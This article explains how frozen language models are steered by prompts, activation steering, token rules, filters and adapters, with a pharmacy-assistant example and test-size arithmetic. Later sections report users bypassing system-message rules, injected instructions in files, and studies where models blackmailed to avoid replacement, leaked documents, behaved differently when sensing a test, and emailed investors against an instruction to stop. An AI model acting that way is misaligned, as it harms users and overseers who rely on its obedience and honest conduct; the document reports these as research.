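# Controlling a pretrained language model without retraining it: cost, modularity and safety

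## What it means to control a model without changing its weights

A language model is a computer program that continues text. During training, an algorithm runs through a very large body of writing and adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until the program predicts that writing well. Anyone who wants the finished model to behave differently, for example to be more polite or to avoid some subject, has two broad options. The first is to retrain it, which changes the weights again. The second is to leave the existing weights as they are and add an instruction, a rule for choosing words, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations, a check on its output, or a small set of removable extra weights.

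In this second approach, the model is called frozen and the added part is called an add-on. The approach is also known as plug-and-play, a name that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) borrowed in *Plug and Play Language Models* from earlier work on generating images. Their method used a small classifier to guide a model while it wrote. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) reviews the many methods that followed and concludes that mechanisms that operate only while a model is running can materially change what a frozen model does. That conclusion is well established, but how efficiently and reliably these mechanisms work is less certain.

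### How a model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the model's nodes. The intermediate results the layers produce are called activations. The model computes new activations for each text but uses the same weights every time.

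At the top of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The result is the next-token distribution. Suppose a reply so far reads "For a child of six, the usual dose is", and only three tokens can follow: "200" with a logit of 2, "one" with a logit of 1, and "something" (as in "something your pharmacist can tell you") with a logit of 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. Many systems draw only from the most probable candidates; Dathathri and colleagues used the top ten. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

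The same request can lead to different replies. Because each token becomes part of the input for those after it, a small change early in a reply can alter all the rest.

### How training sets the weights

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. Over billions or trillions of examples, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next token more probable given the tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and then what looks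 like stray text from web pages.

Instruction tuning trains such a model to answer requests. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the data are requests paired with good responses, and the model is usually scored only on the response. Lambert counts about 10,000 examples in OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 and about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Tülu 3 405B, which went through instruction tuning and further training stages, answers the question about 2006 in two plain sentences and stops.

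Fine-tuning is the general word for further training that changes a model's weights, and instruction tuning is one case of it. Another is training on a specialist collection, such as radiology images. A third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs more explanation because it is so easy to misdescribe. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any reply a score. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to maximise

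average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, has moved from another, Q. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. RLHF therefore optimises a learned score with a penalty for straying from that point. It does not directly optimise human preference, let alone truth or safety, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Training after pretraining can also take a lot of compute. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the share has grown since.

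Calling a model "frozen" means that the person applying the control doesn't change its weights, but the model may have been retrained before that. Most models that people try to control with add-ons are already instruction-tuned. If a two-line instruction makes such a model polite, it works partly because of the developer's earlier retraining. A base model given the same two lines might just add a third line of instructions.

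### Five places to intervene

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's weights to a landscape of possible behaviour, and a reply to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes where the path begins, and an intervention on the activations deflects the path. An add-on can act in five places: the prompt, the activations, small weights attached to the model, the choice of each token, and the finished reply. The paper's comparison does not cover the last two.

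Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant must answer customers politely without giving any medical dosage. A parent asks how much of a fever medicine a six-year-old can have.

The pharmacy's engineers will probably start with the prompt. Chat models take their input in a fixed format with separate slots for the customer's messages, the model's replies, and a system message that the customer does not write. The engineers put the requirement in the system message in ordinary words, perhaps with a sentence for the model to use instead of a dose. These words become part of the text the model continues, so they influence every activation and every probability that follows. The instruction makes "200" less likely after "the usual dose is", and makes the model less likely to begin that sentence, but there generally remains some probability that the model will state the dose.

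An add-on can also act on the activations. In the simplest version the engineers run the model on contrasting texts, such as replies that decline to state a dose and replies that state one, record the activations at some layer, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a steering vector. While the model answers the parent, the software adds a multiple of this vector at the chosen layer:

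new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Politeness is a matter of tone, so it looks like a natural target for this method. The dosage rule is harder because the direction that separates the two sets of examples might also represent other things, such as a general reluctance to mention numbers. In that case, the assistant would also get worse at quoting prices. Ostermann and colleagues list such entangled representations among the open problems.

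An add-on can also act later, changing the next-token distribution just before sampling. Say the engineers write a rule that lowers the logit of any number in digits by 3. In the example above, the logit of "200" falls from 2 to −1, and the three probabilities become 0.09 for "200", 0.67 for "one" and 0.24 for "something". The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.73 (in natural logarithms), a large change for a single token. The rule still fails, because the requirement was about doses, not digits, and the most likely continuation is now "one", as in "one tablet". A trained attribute model is meant to avoid this problem by estimating whether the text as a whole, rather than just the next token, is leading to a dose.

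Once the reply is complete, the engineers can check it before the parent sees it. If a filter finds a dosage, it withholds the reply and either sends a fixed sentence instead or has the model try again. A filter can also choose among several drafts. Dathathri and colleagues mention using their classifier this way, to score several samples and keep the best. Unlike the token rule, this kind of filter can check the whole reply, but it can only reject, replace or choose, so if every draft is curt, there is no polite one to send.

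Finally, the engineers can add a small set of trained weights, called an adapter. They collect example conversations in which the assistant is courteous and refers questions about doses to a pharmacist, and they train the adapter on these while the model's own weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common kind, the trained part is a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to one of the model's large ones. The adapter then influences every token of the reply, much as fine-tuning would. It does not contain the rule in a form that someone could read. The rule is present only in the examples, so the assistant may not follow it in situations the examples omit.

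These routes can be used together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. Its example of a system is ChatGPT, which combines models of different sizes with an interface, content processing and web access. A pharmacy could well use a prompt for tone and a filter for doses, and the customer would interact only with the combined system.

### Frozen, training-free and removable

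Accounts of plug-and-play control tend to conflate three properties: a method leaves the model's weights unchanged, it needs no training of any kind, and it can be removed. A written prompt has all three, which is perhaps why people assume that other methods do too.

Most add-ons need some training, even though the language model itself gets none. Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of attribute model. One was a list of words, which needed no training. The other was a classifier with roughly 1,000 trained parameters per attribute, far fewer than the 345 million in the language model it steered, but somebody still had to collect labelled examples and fit it. A steering vector taken from contrasting prompts also needs examples, but it is computed by running the model and subtracting activations, without optimisation. Two newer methods train a separate component. The one in *Beyond Steering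 Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) works out how to move the activations for a given concept, and the one in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) imitates the effect of a prompt. Both methods leave the language model frozen, but training the component can go wrong in the same ways as any other training run.

Adapters are a borderline case because they can be kept separate from the model or merged into it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains only the added matrices, so an adapter that stays separate is an add-on like the rest. But an engineer can also merge it by adding its weights to the original ones once and storing the result in their place, so that the model runs at its normal speed. The model in use then has different weights, and it is hard to call it frozen. Someone who kept the adapter can subtract it again, as Hu and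 colleagues point out, but someone who has only the merged file cannot. Whether a merge can be undone can depend on which function the engineer calls. The *LoRA* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used open-source library describes one function that merges the adapter without keeping its weights in memory and another that keeps a copy for later unmerging. The same page lists a variant, LoRA-GA, that changes the base weights before training starts, so a model with an adapter is not necessarily frozen.

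| Method | The model's own weights | Preparation | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Unchanged | Write it | Delete the text |
| Word list or token rule | Unchanged | Write it | Switch it off |
| Attribute classifier or trained filter | Unchanged | Train on labelled examples | Switch it off |
| Steering vector from contrasting prompts | Unchanged | Run the model on examples and subtract | Stop adding it |
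| Learned steering component | Unchanged | Train on examples | Stop applying it |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | Unchanged in the standard form | Train on examples | Unload it |
| LoRA adapter, merged | Replaced by the sum | Train on examples, then merge | Subtract a saved copy, or reload the original |
| Full fine-tuning | Changed | Train all the weights | Reload the original, if someone kept it |

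Removing an add-on restores the model, but the replies the add-on influenced stay in the conversation, and the model continues to condition on them. Fully reversing the add-on's effects therefore also requires starting a new conversation.

### The claimed advantages and the main doubt

Supporters of add-ons make three claims. The first is that training takes few resources. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues trained up to 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning does. The second is that one model can provide several behaviours. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes as one shared model plus a hundred adapters, and about 35 terabytes as a hundred full copies. The third is that the change can be reversed quickly. The method of Dathathri and colleagues has a strength setting, and setting it to zero restores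 the original model exactly.

These figures hold for trained weights and storage. They leave out the computation needed to run the add-on with every reply and the work of checking whether it does what its owner wanted.

The main doubt is about that last point. Ostermann and colleagues call an adaptation method reliable if behaviour stays stable across repeated trials, varied inputs and shifting conditions. For the pharmacy, the dosage rule must still hold in the ten-thousandth conversation, and when the parent rephrases the question or asks for half the answer now and half later. They rate prompting's reliability as mixed, based on a reading of the literature that they call indicative rather than definitive, and warn that steering alone guarantees neither robustness nor safety. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues that steering research has concentrated on constructing the signals and left open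 how to evaluate their reliability in deployment. Jin and colleagues, like Heyman and Vandeputte, start from the finding that existing steering methods often do worse than prompting, but both groups then report trained replacements that compare well with prompting on a standard benchmark.

Retraining is not necessarily the safe choice. A fine-tuned model also draws its tokens from a probability distribution, and training rarely reduces the probability of an unwanted reply to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs past current safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The pharmacy needs to know how often each method fails on its own customers' questions, and what else the method changes in the model's behaviour.

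## Stating the requirement and checking what access allows

The pharmacy's engineers cannot yet test any method against the requirement "Never give a dose." They first have to settle six questions, and the answers will rule out some methods before anyone runs an experiment.

1. Which behaviour? Two people reading the same reply should agree on whether it breaks the rule. "No doses" leaves open whether the assistant may repeat the text on the packet, or confirm a figure that the parent typed first.
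2. What failure rate is tolerable? At 10,000 conversations a month, one failure in a thousand means that ten parents a month get a dose. An assistant that refuses everything never states one, so the engineers also need a limit on how often it wrongly declines a harmless question.
3. Will users try to defeat the control? Most of a pharmacy's customers won't, but a worried parent at two in the morning may well keep asking.
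4. Must it hold over long tasks with tools? An assistant that looks up orders, reads leaflets and writes emails takes many more steps than one that only answers questions, and it reads text that nobody at the pharmacy wrote.
5. Who will hold the weights? If another company does, the engineers can use only what that company exposes.
6. How soon must the control be reversible? A rule that turns out to block emergency telephone numbers has to go within minutes, whereas a change of tone can wait for next month's release.

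### Turning a tolerance into a test size

Suppose the pharmacy will accept a dose in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and its engineers run n test conversations without seeing one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

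For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. A hundred clean trials show only that the rate is below about 3%, which could still mean 300 doses a month at the pharmacy's volume.

The rule assumes no failures. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so a team that expects one failure needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim. The team should fix that number in advance, because extending a test until it passes weakens the result. A method will pass reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is only about 22%. To pass 19 times out of 20, the method would have to fail only about once in 58,000 conversations.

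The trials also have to resemble what customers will ask. Thirty replies to each of a hundred questions make 3,000 replies, but they give little evidence about how the model will answer other questions. The grader, whether a person or another model, will also miss some failures. If it catches 80% of doses, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), so reaching the same bound takes 3,750 trials instead of 3,000. If the engineers reword the prompt after a failure and rerun the same questions, they are fitting the prompt to the test, so the final count needs fresh questions.

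### Users who adapt, and tasks with many steps

The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over the kind of requests used in the test, but a person who wants a dose does not pick requests that way. Suppose one odd phrasing, such as a request to check the arithmetic on a child's school worksheet about medicine, gets a dose half the time, and one ordinary customer in a million would use it. It adds 0.00005 percentage points to the average failure rate. A test of 3,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, and a test of 300,000 would still miss it about six times in seven. Someone who searches for such a phrasing and finds it will need about two tries to get a dose, and can make the phrasing more common by posting it online.

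An unskilled user can succeed just by trying many times. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a user who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the answer to the third question is yes, more clean trials won't be enough. The pharmacy needs people or programs that try to break the rule, read each reply and adjust, and it should record how many attempts and how much skill each success took. Such a test can prove that a control is weak, but if no attempt succeeds, the pharmacy learns only that these testers failed in the time they had.

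Long tasks also raise the failure rate, because every step is another chance to fail. A 0.1% failure rate per step becomes 18% over 200 independent steps. To keep the failure rate for the whole task below 0.1%, each step has to fail less than about five times in a million. It therefore makes sense to treat a complete task as one trial, and 3,000 tasks of 200 steps come to 600,000 steps. Even that many steps may make the control look more reliable than it is if the test documents contain no stray instructions. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, that its GPT-6 Astra model can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends auditing those files. For the pharmacy, those files include a supplier's leaflet that tells staff to "always state the dose".

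### The access each method needs

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send it text through a programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever has the weights can also read and change the activations and the token probabilities, so for an open-weight model, each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Methods it allows | Where engineers can get it in late 2026 |
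|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts, filters on requests and replies, choosing among drafts | Any model |
| Token probabilities | If readable: ranking drafts, flagging unlikely wording. If changeable: token rules, attribute models that reweight each next token | Open-weight models; some hosted models, with restrictions |
| Activations | Steering vectors, probes, and methods like that of Dathathri and colleagues | Open-weight models |
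| Full weights | Adapters, merging, fine-tuning | Open-weight models; some providers train a hosted model for the customer and keep the weights |

Reading probabilities and changing them are different permissions. An API may return a probability of 0.67 for "200" without letting the customer lower it. A few hosted models have accepted a fixed bias on chosen tokens. That is enough for the rule about digits but not for an attribute model, which has to recompute its adjustment after every token.

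### What the main hosted models expose

The largest providers have been restricting the access described in the second row. As of October 2026, OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6 that, unless they turn the model's reasoning off, they must remove requests for token probabilities and the temperature setting, which makes the next-token distribution sharper or flatter. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers of the last two cannot get token probabilities.

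Anthropic accepts requests written in OpenAI's format, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists what happens to each setting. The API ignores the settings that return token probabilities or bias particular tokens, without returning an error. An engineer who moved the pharmacy's digit rule to Claude this way would see normal replies and could easily believe the rule was working. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature below 1. Each request returns exactly one reply, so a filter that picks the best of four drafts needs four requests.

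Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. The reply was that the omission is intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

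Some prompt-level controls are also more limited now. Developers used to write the first words of a reply, such as "I can't advise on doses, but", and have the model continue. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, this can now produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2, a customer's software also gets an error if it edits the system message partway through a conversation and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. This affects the sixth question, because deleting a prompt takes effect immediately for new conversations but may break those already under way.

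Providers still offer structured output, which forces the model's reply to fit a format the customer supplies. The pharmacy could define a format that only lets the model choose the number of a reply from an approved list, and the pharmacy's software would then send the approved text. The assistant could give a parent a dose only if someone had included it in an approved reply. It also couldn't say anything new, which may be acceptable for questions about medicines but irritating for everything else.

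None of the request settings in OpenAI's guide or Anthropic's list lets users read or change activations. Users of these models therefore cannot apply steering vectors or probes, however well those methods perform in research.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

Customers of a hosted model could once get around part of this by paying the provider to fine-tune it on their examples. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access that day, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models.

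That last term can leave customers little time to use a tuned model. OpenAI's tuning guide names models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, and OpenAI will shut down the remaining ones, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have eight days to use the result, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to sell dedicated capacity. OpenAI recommends untuned GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but its notice for these models is dated October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown. A team that builds on a hosted model should expect to repeat its 3,000 trials each time the provider retires the model it uses.

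OpenAI gave no reason on its deprecation page for ending the service, but it did in an email to developers. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email as saying that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the software around a model, so the article's wider conclusion that engineering effort is moving there deserves some caution. The email's reasons are about convenience and demand. They include no failure rates, and OpenAI's guide still describes a fine-tuned model as one that "more reliably produces your desired style and content". The closure is therefore weak evidence that a prompt can meet a strict requirement.

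Other companies still offered training when OpenAI made its announcement. Sawers names Google, for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon, for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Google Cloud's *Supported capabilities* listed supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 in December 2025, but Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so a customer should check which versions a service covers. Microsoft's Foundry service fine-tunes models with LoRA, so the customer is buying an adapter rather than a fully retrained model. Cloud companies also rent out computing infrastructure for training open-weight models. Google's *End-to-end guide* shows developers how to fine-tune its open-weight Gemma 4 31B on the Tülu 3 data.

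### How far open-weight models trail

Methods in the lower half of the access table usually require an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in time. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

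The lag depends on the day of measurement and on the task. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. On general ability, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months, similar to the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

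A pharmacy assistant probably loses little by using a model three or even six months behind the best closed models, since closed models could already answer customers politely long before that. The lag may matter more for long tasks with tools. A team that can only afford to run a smaller open-weight model will give up more than any of these figures suggest. But AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that an organisation can host an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and depend on it as a stable base. No provider can withdraw it on three months' notice, so a test result stays valid for as long as the team doesn't change the system and its customers keep asking the same sorts of questions.

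Open-weight models can also be less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A team that downloads a model like this has to add and test refusals that a hosted provider might have built in.

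## Controlling behaviour through the prompt

The pharmacy can try a written prompt on whichever model it picks. A prompt takes an afternoon to write and a minute to change, and the pharmacists can read it and object to it. If the prompt passes the tests, the engineers may need nothing else. Otherwise, they can see from the failed conversations what a more expensive method would have to fix.

Once the rule is in the system message, the engineers can add worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. One example might show the assistant referring a parent who asks for a dose to a pharmacist. Another might show it telling a customer the price of a thermometer, so that the examples don't all end in a refusal. Examples can help even with a base model, which continues patterns but might not follow a bare instruction. They also make the prompt longer, and the model may copy unintended features,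 such as the length of the sample replies.

### Why the system message outranks the user

A model receives the system message and the user's question as one long input. Special markers show where each begins, but developers must train the model to prioritise one over the other. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared describing these priorities in a system message with training the model on examples of them. Training worked far better, and combining the two sometimes worked best.

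Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the order that OpenAI now uses: system messages from the model's provider, then messages from the developer of the application, then the user's, then text that tools return. The pharmacy's prompt is a developer message in this scheme. The rule for conflicts starts from all possible replies and goes down the list:

allowed replies = allowed replies ∩ replies this role permits, unless that leaves none, in which case ignore this role's instruction

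A ban on doses rules out every reply that contains one. If the parent then writes "answer in Spanish", the model should comply, because many replies satisfy both instructions. But no reply can satisfy both the ban and a request to "just give me the number", so in that case the model should keep to the ban.

Models learn this rule imperfectly. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models, which followed single constraints 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. When the system message and the user disagreed, GPT-4o followed the instruction with priority in only 41% of its replies on average, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 16%.

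More training helps a model resist messages that try to override its rules. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, using a second model to write such messages and a short program to check whether each reply kept the rules. In conflicts between developer and user, which is the pharmacy's case, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes the boundary as brittle, because a model can give a user's request more internal weight than the system message.

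Because the ranking comes from training, the same prompt can have a stronger or weaker effect on a new version of the model. A team that downloads an open-weight model has to find out how much of this training the model received.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Improving a prompt by hand means reading the failures, guessing at their causes and rewording the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates that loop. The optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), needs a starting prompt, example tasks, a scoring method and, ideally, written comments on each reply. It never changes the model's weights.

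1. Split the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation task.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only that one.
3. Run it on a few feedback tasks and record the model's reasoning, its output, the scores and any comments, such as "gives 5 ml in the last line".
4. Show all this to a language model and ask it to diagnose the failures and write a revised prompt.
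5. Run the revision on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, score the revision on the whole validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

Always picking the best prompt in step 2 tends to get the search stuck on one strategy. GEPA instead finds the prompts with the top score on each validation task. Suppose prompt A passes nine of ten questions and fails only the one about a school worksheet, B passes six including the worksheet, and C passes five that A also passes. GEPA drops C because it passes no question that A fails. A is among the best on nine questions and B on six, so GEPA picks A with probability 9/15 and B with probability 6/15, and the search can still build on whatever in B's wording helps with the worksheet question. On four tasks, this rule gained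 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always refining the best prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO has the model answer each question several times and gives every answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the answers with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Each answer contributes only a number to the update, whereas GEPA's rewriting model can also read why the answer failed. This is the main argument for expecting GEPA to need fewer trial runs, or rollouts.

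The experiment used Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
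| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts, against GRPO's budget of 24,000. Counting all the rollouts in each GEPA search, the ratio averages about six. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result. GRPO's budget matters more to the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so training may have stopped too early at 24,000.

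Later work suggests that GEPA's 2025 win over reinforcement learning depended on a small budget. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including Agrawal, write that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from updating weights. They ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps or until it levelled off, and got the best results by alternating it with GEPA. On predicting the output of code, the estimated ceiling was 47.4% for the combination and 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone. On a hard version of HoVer, it was 25.0% against 17.3%. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA's ceiling may be lower because it explores less well, making a few large changes to a prompt where reinforcement learning makes many small updates.

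Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asked whether GEPA needs to diagnose failures. A simpler method has a model write prompts from a few randomly chosen solved examples, scores each prompt and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1-mini, it tied with GEPA on average over the same six tasks, using 1,761 rollouts instead of 3,936 and $7.70 of computing instead of $11.34. GEPA still scored six points higher on HotpotQA, and the tie is based on a single run.

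GEPA again improved on the starting prompt in Chen's rerun, by 11 points on Qwen3 8B. But the starting prompt scored 47.3 on AIME in this rerun, 20 points above the original figure and 9 above the score GRPO had reached after training. Some difference in set-up evidently affected the AIME score more than either optimiser did, which is a reason to distrust small gaps in the table.

GEPA can also fail on a small budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that with 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged; with 1,000 calls, only 5% did. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA overfitted when it had 30 training examples, and on one task an unoptimised stock prompt scored 70.0%, higher than the prompts from any optimiser that learned from its failures. Rewording the prompt is sometimes not enough. On HoVer and IFBench, the rival optimiser in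 *FAPO* (2026) had to change the surrounding pipeline, for example by adding more document searches.

The pharmacy could reasonably try a good standard prompt first, then the cheap search, then GEPA. Any optimiser will exploit a flawed grader. For example, if the grader recognises only digits, a prompt that leads the model to write "two teaspoons" will score well. The winning prompt is text, though, so someone can read it before using it.

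### What happens when a prompt forbids something

These benchmarks measure how well a model does a task. A safety rule has to hold even when the model has a reason to break it, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested this in 2025 with 16 models in simulated companies. In the main scenario, a model managed a company's email under a system prompt telling it to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. In a second scenario, a competitor asked for confidential documents.

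The researchers then added three prohibitions to the system prompt, including "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage." Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and leaking fell from 96% to 75%. With 100 runs per condition, sampling error is nine or ten points either way, so both drops are too large to be explained by sampling error, but the remaining rates are still too high for a company to accept.

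The rates do not predict what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to provoke Claude models and closed off the harmless options. Without a threat or a conflicting goal, the 16 models almost never misbehaved. The goal in the prompt also mattered. In a version with no threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A team that worries about prohibitions should also check what goals the rest of its prompt gives the model.

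*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 repeat on 22 models, ran each condition 100 times. These are some of its blackmail rates:

| Model | No safety instruction | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

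The same kind of instruction nearly eliminated misbehaviour in one model and had no effect in another. Its effect also varied by offence. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut leaking from 54% to 12% but left blackmail at 64%. Prompts can also increase misbehaviour. When told in the prompt that all strategies were acceptable, V4 Pro leaked in every run.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at zero even with that permission, so the prompt cannot have restrained them. Training is the most likely cause, but the models may also have recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, said in its replies that the scenario was a test. Anthropic earlier found that Claude Opus 4, when told to consider whether it was in a test, blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was and 55.1% of those where it decided the situation was real. In any case, zero in 100 runs shows only that the rate is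 below about 3%, by the 3/n rule.

A model that does well on old test scenarios can still fail in new ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report substantial progress on the blackmail tests but also describe other failures. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud while working on a company founder's laptop. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later emailed the investors. Some readers will approve of that email, but sending it violated a direct instruction.

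### Quick to change, and quick to get wrong

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". By the following evening xAI had reversed the edit and promised further checks.

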